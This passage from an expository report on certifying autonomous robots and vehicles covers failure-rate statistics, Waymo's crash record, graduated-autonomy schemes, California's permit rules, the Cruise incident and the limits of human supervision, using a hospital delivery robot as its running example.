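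Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Engineers fix each bug they find, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

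Zhao and colleagues accept the same kind of extrapolation from a falling intervention rate when planning a test programme, but reject it as a basis for safety claims. A robot might need less help every month because it has stopped getting stuck behind beds, while its chance of falling downstairs stays the same.

The delivery robots have a far easier target than the flight computer. One drastic mistake in 100,000 hours is 100,000 times as frequent as one in 10 billion hours, so a large fleet can test for it directly. A small hospital can't run enough jobs to test its robots this way. If its limit were one drastic mistake in a million jobs, a single robot doing 1,000 jobs a week would need about 58 years to complete 3 million jobs without one.

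### Using less serious events

The hospital can shorten the test by counting events more common than drastic mistakes, such as light contact with a person. Suppose past records show one serious injury for every 500 light contacts. If the fleet makes 20 light contacts in 100,000 hours, the hospital would expect 0.04 serious injuries in that time, or one in 2.5 million hours. If it counted only serious injuries and saw none in those 100,000 hours, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 33,000 hours.

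Nearly all of that improvement comes from the 500-to-1 ratio, which may not hold for a new robot. A policy that brakes earlier could reduce light contacts without affecting falls down stairs, since a robot can fall without touching anyone first. Counting minor events works best when they have the same causes as serious ones. Reweighted simulation is another shortcut, but it depends on an accurate simulator.

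### Using what is known before the test

The 3/*n* rule leaves out everything the hospital knew before the test. If engineers have verified the emergency brake, for example, the hospital has reason to expect few collisions. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates, together called the *prior*, and updates them with the test results. But a test without failures provides so little information about very low failure rates that the answer depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

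Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid specifying the whole prior. In its simplest form, the assessor makes one main statement: "I am θ confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε." The method then finds the least favourable prior that agrees with it. For a clean record, this puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above the tolerable rate *p*, where an unsafe robot is hardest to detect. After *n* clean hours, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least:

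θ*e*^(−ε*n*) / [θ*e*^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)*e*^(−*pn*)]

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem and set ε at a hundredth of the human death rate. The same calculation works for the delivery robots, with ε at one drastic mistake in 10 million hours.

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is 100 times better than the limit | Miles without a death | Clean hours for the delivery robots |
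|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
| Not used (3/*n* rule) | 275 million | 300,000 |

Strong evidence beforehand would cut the hospital's test from 150 days to 38, while weak evidence would lengthen it to 260. The two methods require about the same number of hours when the prior confidence is 50%, but a 95% result means a 95% probability only in the Bayesian method.

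The method requires much more evidence once failures have occurred. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, with 43 deaths in the record, it requires 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has not specified how likely such rates are.

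The 90% is the weak point of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be sound. Such a history may exist for a delivery robot's brake, but there may be no comparable systems for a new kind of learned policy. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough assessments before operation were badly wrong.

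### Justifying the next period

The hospital may be able to predict the robots' reliability for one short period at a time, rather than for their whole working lives. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, though it could eventually make hundreds of millions. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

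Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this practice into a method for limiting risk as a new system enters service. A simplified version for the delivery robots starts with 90% confidence that they have no fault that could cause a drastic mistake. If they do have one, its rate *r* could be anything. After *n* clean hours, the chance that the next *m* hours will also be clean is at least the lowest value, over all possible *r*, of:

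[0.9 + 0.1*e*^(−*r*(*n* + *m*))] / [0.9 + 0.1*e*^(−*rn*)]

If the fleet has run for 10,000 hours without trouble, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without trouble is at least 99.6%. The chance is at least 97.4% for another 10,000 hours and at least 92.7% for another 100,000. Small extensions are therefore much easier to justify than large ones.

These figures depend on a high chance that the robots have no dangerous fault at all, which is a bold assumption for a learned policy working among patients. We can instead assume a very low rate of harm, but only if the next period is short enough that harm at that rate would be unlikely.

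The method also can't remove the risk of the first period, when the hospital has no clean hours and relies entirely on its prior confidence. Patients in that period bear a risk so that later patients can benefit from the evidence. A clean result doesn't prove that starting was justified, because a fleet that makes drastic mistakes at ten times the hospital's limit would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 hours without one.

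According to the summary in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues reply that this kind of gradual approach is inevitable, because any safety claim made before operation has a real chance of being wrong. That is a good reason to start small if the hospital starts at all, but it doesn't show that the prior evidence is strong enough to start.

### When the robot or its surroundings change

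All these calculations assume that the robots and their working conditions stay the same. After a year of 52,000 trouble-free trips under an unchanged policy, the 3/*n* rule puts a robot's rate of trouble below about 1 in 17,000 trips. If a new policy arrives every 4,000 trips, the bound for the current version is never better than about 1 in 1,300.

Discarding all the old evidence is usually too harsh, because an update may change very little. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it a new version can inherit. They started with a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to match the human rate with 90% prior confidence. The further miles needed depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

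- If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles.
- At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the first version needed because the assessor was 90% confident that the first version was far safer than human drivers, but only 80% confident that the new version was at least as good as the first. For the delivery robots, 99% confidence would require about 21,000 more trouble-free hours, or just over ten days' work.

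A very long clean record can even increase the testing that a new version needs. The record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and an almost perfect version is easy to make worse. In the least favourable case, testing then mainly has to rule out the possibility that the update made the system worse, even though the assessor thought this unlikely.

Moving robots to a new site raises the same problem even if the software doesn't change, because they may meet dangerous situations more often there. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult conditions made up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so they assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios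 could replace only about 120 summer ones.

A robot that keeps learning in service raises these doubts again with every change. Suppose it updates its policy each night and the hospital is 99% confident that any one update does no harm. If the updates are independent, the hospital can be only about 37% confident that 100 updates were all harmless.

If a robot's backup controller stays fixed, some of the evidence from its past operation is easier to reuse after its learned part changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety system prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because new behaviour can also create dangers that the safety system has to handle. For example, if a delivery robot learns to take corners faster, the same brake has less time to work.

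### Waymo's safety record

Driverless taxis now provide far more evidence than Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet of 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of roads in those areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

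The percentages and differences that Waymo publishes imply the following crash counts. The intervals use the standard exact method for small counts and don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
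| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The table also shows the danger of using minor events to predict serious ones. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious crashes, but there were three. The prediction would have made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they were, but the same method could make another fleet look safer than it is.

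The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, checked the record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

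The two methods agree, which makes the result more convincing, though both use crash reports from the companies and mileage that Waymo supplies. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that comparison is based on two Waymo crashes.

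One criticism is that about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries. Empty cars may therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it.

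Another criticism is that average human driving is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this point in its headline. Teoh and colleagues note that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating them doesn't by itself make a car safe. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. Such drivers would have to be about 5.6 times safer than average to match Waymo's injury record.

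The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on city streets in these five areas. It is also enough to show a large reduction in serious injuries, although the size of that reduction is uncertain. It doesn't include driving on freeways or in heavy snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to new cities or other companies.

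The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Even if there had been no deaths in its 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

A local comparison is more favourable, but a single crash could decide whether the difference between Waymo and human drivers is statistically significant. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply that human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have a 1.7% chance of having at most one fatal crash and a 6% chance of having at most two.

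The record also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If a new release were five times as likely to cause a serious crash as the average so far, it would still have about a one in three chance of driving 20 million miles without one. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works.

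Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses. The record also cannot show how safe the cars would be without the remote staff they can contact for help.

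## Raising and lowering autonomy in steps

A hospital needs hundreds of thousands of hours of robot operation before it can leave its robots unsupervised, and it can only get them by letting the robots work. With *graduated autonomy*, the hospital can build up those hours by granting independence in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. People supervise the robots while evidence is most limited.

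For the delivery robot, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Define the grant, meaning the permission for one robot to do one task at one site, such as carrying linen on the third floor at night.
2. Choose the next step and keep it small. A technician might watch the robot on a screen instead of walking beside it.
3. State what evidence that step requires before collecting any.
4. Run the robot under supervision until the evidence is complete.
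5. Have a named person decide whether to promote it.
6. Keep measuring after the promotion.
7. Lower the robot's autonomy automatically if a measurement crosses a limit set in advance.

A person decides whether to promote a robot, but demotion is automatic, because promoting a dangerous robot can injure a patient, while demoting a safe one only wastes some of a technician's time. Automatic demotion also works when the person who approved the robot is reluctant to admit that it has got worse.

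### ARC's grants and caps

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), which the company Wybe Labs published in September, is the most detailed recent proposal of this kind for robots. ARC stands for Autonomous Robotics Compliance and has three layers. The first tests the robot's AI model on ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's benchmark for physical safety. The second, CRAB, has an independent body score the whole robot on eight abilities. The third, LEA, sets what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Wybe Labs wrote both CRAB and LEA, so it has an interest in their success. Eide and Holt present ARC as a proposal for testing, and no regulator has adopted it.

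ARC illustrates the second layer with invented scores for a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot's weighted average is 857, but it gets a conditional pass because its generalisation score of 720 is below the minimum of 750. Scoring each ability separately prevents good conversation skills from making up for poor handling of unfamiliar situations.

In the third layer, a robot can hold several grants at different levels of autonomy. A person operates the robot remotely at A0. The robot assists at A1 and does a task under supervision at A2. A3 is "conditional autonomy" and A4 is "limited high autonomy". A5 would mean working without supervision or domain limits. ARC offers no route to A5 because Eide and Holt think the available evidence can't support it.

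How closely the robot touches people and how it learns both limit its level:

| Feature of the grant | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|
| Physical assistance, such as helping someone stand | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions | A1 |
| Frozen policy | A4 |
| Gated updates | A4 |
| Learning on site | A3 |
| Learning shared across a fleet | A2, unless each site gates the updates |

When more than one cap applies to a robot, the lowest one holds. A delivery robot that learns on site can reach A3, but only A2 if it also helps patients out of bed. ARC also distinguishes controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private homes. Evidence from a factory doesn't count towards a grant in a hospital, and evidence from a hospital doesn't count towards one in a home.

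The learning caps contradict the argument that full autonomy requires learning in service. Under ARC, a robot that changes itself while working may have less autonomy than one that can't change at all, because it loses test evidence when it changes.

When something goes wrong, the robot must follow a *fallback ladder*. It secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits for help. Because someone has to be available to help, a robot that depends on this ladder is not fully autonomous in the strict sense, even at A4.

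Demotion needs no human decision. If a grant fails its monitored conditions, ARC suspends it and lowers it by one level. A near miss or minor injury also suspends the grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

### What 400 supervised hours can show

For A3 in an institution where the robot works near people, ARC requires:

- at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site
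- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours
- at least 98% "fallback integrity", a measure of how reliably the robot follows the ladder
- no unresolved near miss or injury

Eide and Holt call these values proposals and "not empirically validated optima". The first two don't fit together well. In 400 hours, a rate of 0.25 per 100 hours allows exactly one intervention. The calculation behind the 3/*n* rule gives these upper bounds on the true rate:

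| Interventions in 400 hours | Observed rate per 100 hours | 95% upper bound per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

So even a robot that needed no interventions during the trial could have a true rate three times the permitted one. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.25 takes about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or about 1,900 hours with one. For a robot that works 20 hours a day, that means 60 or 95 days instead of 20.

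The 400-hour test can detect a robot that constantly needs rescuing, but it is poor at distinguishing acceptable robots from slightly worse ones. A robot that needs help at exactly the permitted rate has a 26% chance of failing. One that needs help at twice that rate has a 41% chance of passing, and one at four times the rate has a 9% chance.

It provides even less evidence about drastic mistakes. After 400 hours without one, the upper bound on their rate is about one in 133 hours, far above the hospital's limit of one in 100,000. Counting near misses helps, but most of the evidence still has to come from other sources.

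ARC sets a requirement for fallback integrity but gives no formula for it. If it is the share of emergencies in which the robot follows the ladder, demonstrating 98% takes 149 emergencies without a lapse. But the ladder ends with a person coming to help. If each visit counts as an intervention, a robot that passes can have had only one visit, so there is almost nothing to measure. If visits don't count, the intervention rate leaves out much of the help the robot needs. ARC counts only interventions "attributable to robot behaviour", which could support either reading.

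The hospital should decide before the test whether calls for help count as failures. Counting every call gives developers a reason to make the robot call less often. It would also make robot B, which stops safely in about 5% of its jobs, fail within hours, while the far more dangerous robot A might pass.

The rule that the hours must come from the same site is also strict. According to Eide and Holt, Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries by its Moxi robot, yet a hospital buying its first Moxi would still need the full 400 hours. The rule discards evidence from other sites that a Bayesian calculation could partly reuse.

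Automatic demotion can also be too sensitive. Suppose the hospital rechecks the same intervention limit every 400 hours, and a robot's true rate is only 0.1 interventions per 100 hours. The robot will fail about 6% of the checks. With 18 checks a year, it has about a two in three chance of losing a level at least once, although nothing is wrong with it. Setting the demotion limit somewhat higher than the promotion limit would prevent many of these false alarms, but the hospital would react more slowly to a real decline.

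### Counting corrections and successes

ARC promotes a robot for a whole class of tasks, whereas *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) promotes one skill at a time. Its scheme is for software agents that learn a professional's way of working. For each skill, an agent first watches, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that needs approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. A delivery robot could similarly drive along corridors alone while still needing approval to enter a lift.

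The agent's work on a skill is divided into windows of equal size, and ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a tier if all of these hold:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs pass a quality score, if a validated scorer exists.
- A person authorises the promotion.

Suppose the robot takes 100 lift rides per window, and people correct 8, 5, 3 and then 1 of them. With a limit of 2%, it meets the first two conditions. But a robot that needed no corrections in any window would fail the first condition, because its correction rate did not fall. Letting a perfect record pass would fix this, but improvement is still a strange thing to require. It is evidence that the robot learns, whereas the decision to leave the robot alone with the lifts depends on how well it uses them now.

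Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend planting occasional errors to find out. Their small pilot used 40 to 60 written prompts in each condition and tested quality monitoring, not the promotion rule.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, counts successes instead of corrections. A system moves from constant human monitoring to autonomy within a defined domain, with a person on standby, after "typically hundreds of successful operations". Three hundred successes without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 100. A robot that causes an accident once in 1,000 operations has a 74% chance of completing 300 without one, so 300 successes are weak evidence of safety in a laboratory that handles toxic or explosive materials.

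Under the rule in *Safe-SDL*, a system drops to a lower level automatically after an incident and can rise again only when people have found the root cause and verified the correction. This is better than the rule in *The Digital Apprentice*, which lets an agent return by meeting the original promotion conditions again, with a new authorisation. Meeting those conditions again may be enough for a common fault. But if a delivery robot has rolled off a staircase because of a fault that appears once in 50,000 hours, another 400 good hours would be almost no evidence that the fault is gone.

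### Replay and shadow running

Some evidence doesn't require giving the robot any control. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose five stages for AI agents that make maps from satellite images after disasters:

1. The agent takes a benchmark that includes questions it can't answer from the data.
2. It replays past emergencies, using only the images available at the time, and testers compare its maps with those that analysts delivered.
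3. It runs during live emergencies, but nobody releases its maps.
4. Its maps enter the normal system of human quality control.
5. It handles a few low-risk jobs by itself, and loses that permission if its performance drifts.

Emergency services set the thresholds between the stages. For the first stage, Angelidis and colleagues suggest measuring the chance that *k* repeated runs of the same task would all be correct. If *c* of *n* runs were correct, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 runs has an estimated 126/252, or 50%, chance of succeeding in all of five runs, so its 90% success rate alone could make it seem more ready to be left unsupervised than it is.

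Angelidis and colleagues also reviewed 12 published benchmarks. Only one repeated its runs, and only three included impossible tasks. On one of those three, the model that did best on solvable tasks correctly rejected 17% of the impossible ones, while another model rejected 90%. An agent with a high success rate may therefore still fail to stop when it should. The researchers conclude that current agents should only assist human analysts.

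The third stage is called *shadow running*. A technician could drive the delivery robot while the learned policy records what it would have done, and testers would then examine every disagreement. NASA introduced AEGIS, software that plans scientific observations on Mars, in a similar way. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how AEGIS carried out more and more of the planning steps before its operators let it make an observation.

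Shadow running tests a robot's maps better than its movement. Analysts can judge a map before its release, but if the policy would have turned left and the technician drove straight, nobody sees what the left turn would have led to. The robot also never has to recover from its own mistakes, which is where imitation learning tends to fail.

Another method that Hobbs and colleagues describe partly solves this. Two spacecraft stay 50 kilometres apart, but each receives a false position for the other, so they can practise flying 1 kilometre apart. The hospital could likewise run the robot in an empty hall while feeding it simulated patients. Its wheels, brakes and motors would be real and its mistakes would have consequences, but nobody could get hurt. The test would still be limited by how realistically the simulator represents patients.

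Hobbs and colleagues rate a system's readiness and people's trust in it on separate scales. During trials of a European rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, the operators began to give it more complex tasks after it had performed as expected for several days. Several good days can raise trust considerably, but they barely lower the upper bound on the probability of a rare failure.

### Robots that learn when to ask

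A single level of autonomy for a whole hospital is crude, because some doors and crossings are much harder than others. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns which level suits each situation. At level 0 a person performs the action. At level 1 the robot asks for approval before acting, at level 2 it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it acts alone.

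The robot chooses an action and a level together. T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the chance that action *a* takes the robot from situation *s* to situation *s*′, and τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the same chance when a person takes over. λ is the robot's estimate of how the person will respond. The chance of reaching *s*′ is then:

- Level 0: τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)
- Level 1: λ(approve) × T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + λ(refuse) × [*s* = *s*′]
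- Level 2: λ(no override) × T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + λ(override) × τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)
- Level 3: T(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

The bracket equals 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot gets through a door on 90% of its attempts, and a nurse approves 80% of its requests. At level 1, its chance of getting through is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. At level 2, if a watching nurse overrides the robot 10% of the time and always gets it through when overriding, its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 91%.

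Each choice also has a cost, which combines the cost of the action, the cost of operating at that level and the effort it demands from people. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total cost, using only the levels that its *autonomy profile* κ(*s*, *a*) allows. Basich and colleagues define the robot's *competence* as the level it would choose if it knew exactly how the person responds:

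χ(*s*, *a*) = the level *l* that minimises *q*(*s*, (*a*, *l*); λᴴ)

Here *q* is the expected total cost and λᴴ describes the person's true responses. The robot must get a person's permission before trying a level outside its profile, a rule called *gated exploration*. Basich and colleagues proved that the robot eventually settles on its competence in every situation. The proof assumes that the person answers consistently, that the robot keeps meeting every situation, and that the person would permit every level on the way to the best one.

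In a simulation, a campus delivery robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions on its first run. By run 150, after about 275 human responses, it did 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person. When its tasks varied, it needed about 450 runs and 375 responses to choose nearly the best level of autonomy across the whole campus.

A robot can fail to learn from a person's approvals and refusals if it doesn't detect what the person notices. If it can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds of door apart, sensible responses look random to it. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) had the robot look for such unpredictable responses, then search its unused sensor data for a feature that explained them. With varied tasks, this robot chose the best level of autonomy in nearly all situations, while the original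 version improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, it used only one crossing, so it never learned that visibility matters at crossings.

For a hospital, the method's weak point is how it defines competence. It defines it as the lowest-cost level of autonomy, which is the safest level only if the costs and the model of the world include the danger. Competence also depends on what the person believes, so an overconfident nurse makes the robot count as more competent. At level 3, the robot works alone and receives no feedback, so the model gives it no way to detect that the floor has become slippery and it should start asking again. The method is good for finding where supervision is wasted, but the hospital would need a separate monitor to detect when the robot's autonomy should be lowered.

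### California's permits

California law requires driverless vehicles to be tested in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for these vehicles on 28 April 2026. A car must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before its manufacturer can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase. Before the first phase, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires tests in controlled conditions that resemble each intended operating domain.

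A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete the 50,000 miles required for a phase in only five days. Meeting this requirement is also weak evidence of safety. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. A car with five times that rate would have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

The decision therefore depends on how the DMV judges the manufacturer's evidence. The rules say deployment must not pose an "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

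A permit covers a stated domain, and seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, require a new decision. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to submit updated safety evidence and drive another 25,000 test miles to change a deployed car's permit in one of these ways.

| Scheme | What moves up | Evidence required | What lowers autonomy |
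|---|---|---|---|
| Eide and Holt | One robot, for one class of task at one site | 400 hours, few interventions, reliable fallback | Automatic rule |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Low and falling correction rate | Automatic rule |
| *Safe-SDL* | A laboratory system | Hundreds of operations without an incident | Automatic rule |
| Angelidis and colleagues | An agent's role | Five stages, with thresholds that the user sets | Failing a stage, or drift |
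| Basich and colleagues | One action in one situation | A person's approvals and overrides | No feedback once the robot acts alone |
| California DMV | A manufacturer's vehicles in a stated domain | 50,000 miles per phase and a safety case | Officials' decision |

Only California among the six has years of experience with demotion. Its DMV can revoke a permit, and the new rules also let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions.

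### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect it went back to the first phase.

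Pulling over was meant to be a safe fallback. In ARC's ladder, the robot similarly withdraws to a safe position before it notifies anyone. A delivery robot that has knocked a patient down could do further harm by withdrawing. The ladder needs a rule that the robot stays still after any contact with a person until someone has checked.

The Cruise case also shows a gap in ARC. Each ARC grant covers one identified robot, so a serious injury would revoke only the grant of the robot that caused it. Cruise recalled 950 cars because they shared the faulty software. A demotion rule for a fleet has to cover every robot that could have the same fault.

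More miles in each testing phase would not have helped much either. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, which is at least 200 times the mileage of a phase. Testers had a better chance of finding the fault by simulating a person trapped under the car.

The DMV demoted Cruise 22 days after the crash and said the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise did not at first disclose that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. An automatic rule would have been no faster if it had relied on the same reports. The hospital should therefore have the robot's records sent directly to whoever applies the demotion rule, not through the supplier.

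Cruise had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tying the evidence together in a safety case

No single test in these schemes can show that a robot stays within a strict harm limit, so someone has to combine the simulations, supervised hours, engineering analysis and past incidents into one argument, called a *safety case* or assurance case. California's testing rules define it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It has to cover 14 topics, including the operating domain, testing, remote assistance, cybersecurity and misuse.

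A safety case starts with a main claim, which its writers divide into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it makes fewer than one drastic mistake in 100,000 hours on the third floor. Part of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The tests match the ward | Counts of beds, visitors and wet floors at each hour | Building work or new equipment |
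| The robot can stop in time | Analysis of the braking rule and trials on wet and dry floors | A longer stopping distance than expected |
| It stays away from the stairs | A search for simulated failures, checked against real trials | Any approach closer than the permitted distance |
| Staff mistakes don't lead to injuries | Simulated deliveries with deliberate operator errors | A new control screen |
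| An update doesn't undo any of this | Repeated tests of everything the update could affect | Every update |

Each entry in the last column is an assumption in the safety case that the hospital can monitor. If one fails, the hospital can lower the robot's autonomy without waiting for an injury. For example, if the robot's stopping distance rises from 1.05 to 1.3 metres, the hospital can bar it from working at visiting time, starting that same day.

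Writing the argument down also exposes gaps between the claims. For example, the braking analysis might be based on a load of at most 30 kilograms, while the trials used an empty robot. The conclusion could then be wrong even if each piece of evidence is sound.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what six British regulatory and assurance bodies wanted from such a case: evidence about fallback modes as well as normal operation, explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and proof that the safety system is independent of the AI. They also wanted more evidence for robots with more complex functions.

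The same bodies expected proof that human operators can intervene when needed. That evidence is useful at every supervised step but no longer applies at the last one, full autonomy. A hospital therefore can't reuse a supervised robot's safety case unchanged once it removes the supervisor. Wherever the case relied on a technician noticing a spill or pressing the stop button, the hospital needs new evidence that the robot can manage without the technician.

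Safety cases can also go wrong, because the people who write them usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved in the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

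The DMV may bring in outside experts when it reviews a manufacturer's case. A hospital could go further by paying an independent team, with access to the same records as the supplier, to argue against giving the robot more autonomy.

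## Deciding whether to remove the human supervisor

The last step towards full autonomy removes the person who can still step in. When a hospital considers taking that step with its delivery robots, the fair comparison is between the robots alone and the robots with the supervisor it actually employs. That supervisor might be a technician who has been watching ten robots on a screen since midnight and hasn't seen any of them do anything dangerous for months. No robot alone could match one whose supervisor notices every mistake and always responds correctly, but the technician can't be expected to do that.

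### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People tend to supervise a machine less well as the machine gets better. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the computer is controlling it properly. But studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

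Taking over is also harder than it looks, because manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation, and is usually dealing with an unusual failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

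Alarms can help a technician who has stopped looking at the screen, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge also advised against making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. More than three decades later, Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, found these problems still unresolved.

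### The Uber death and Google's decision

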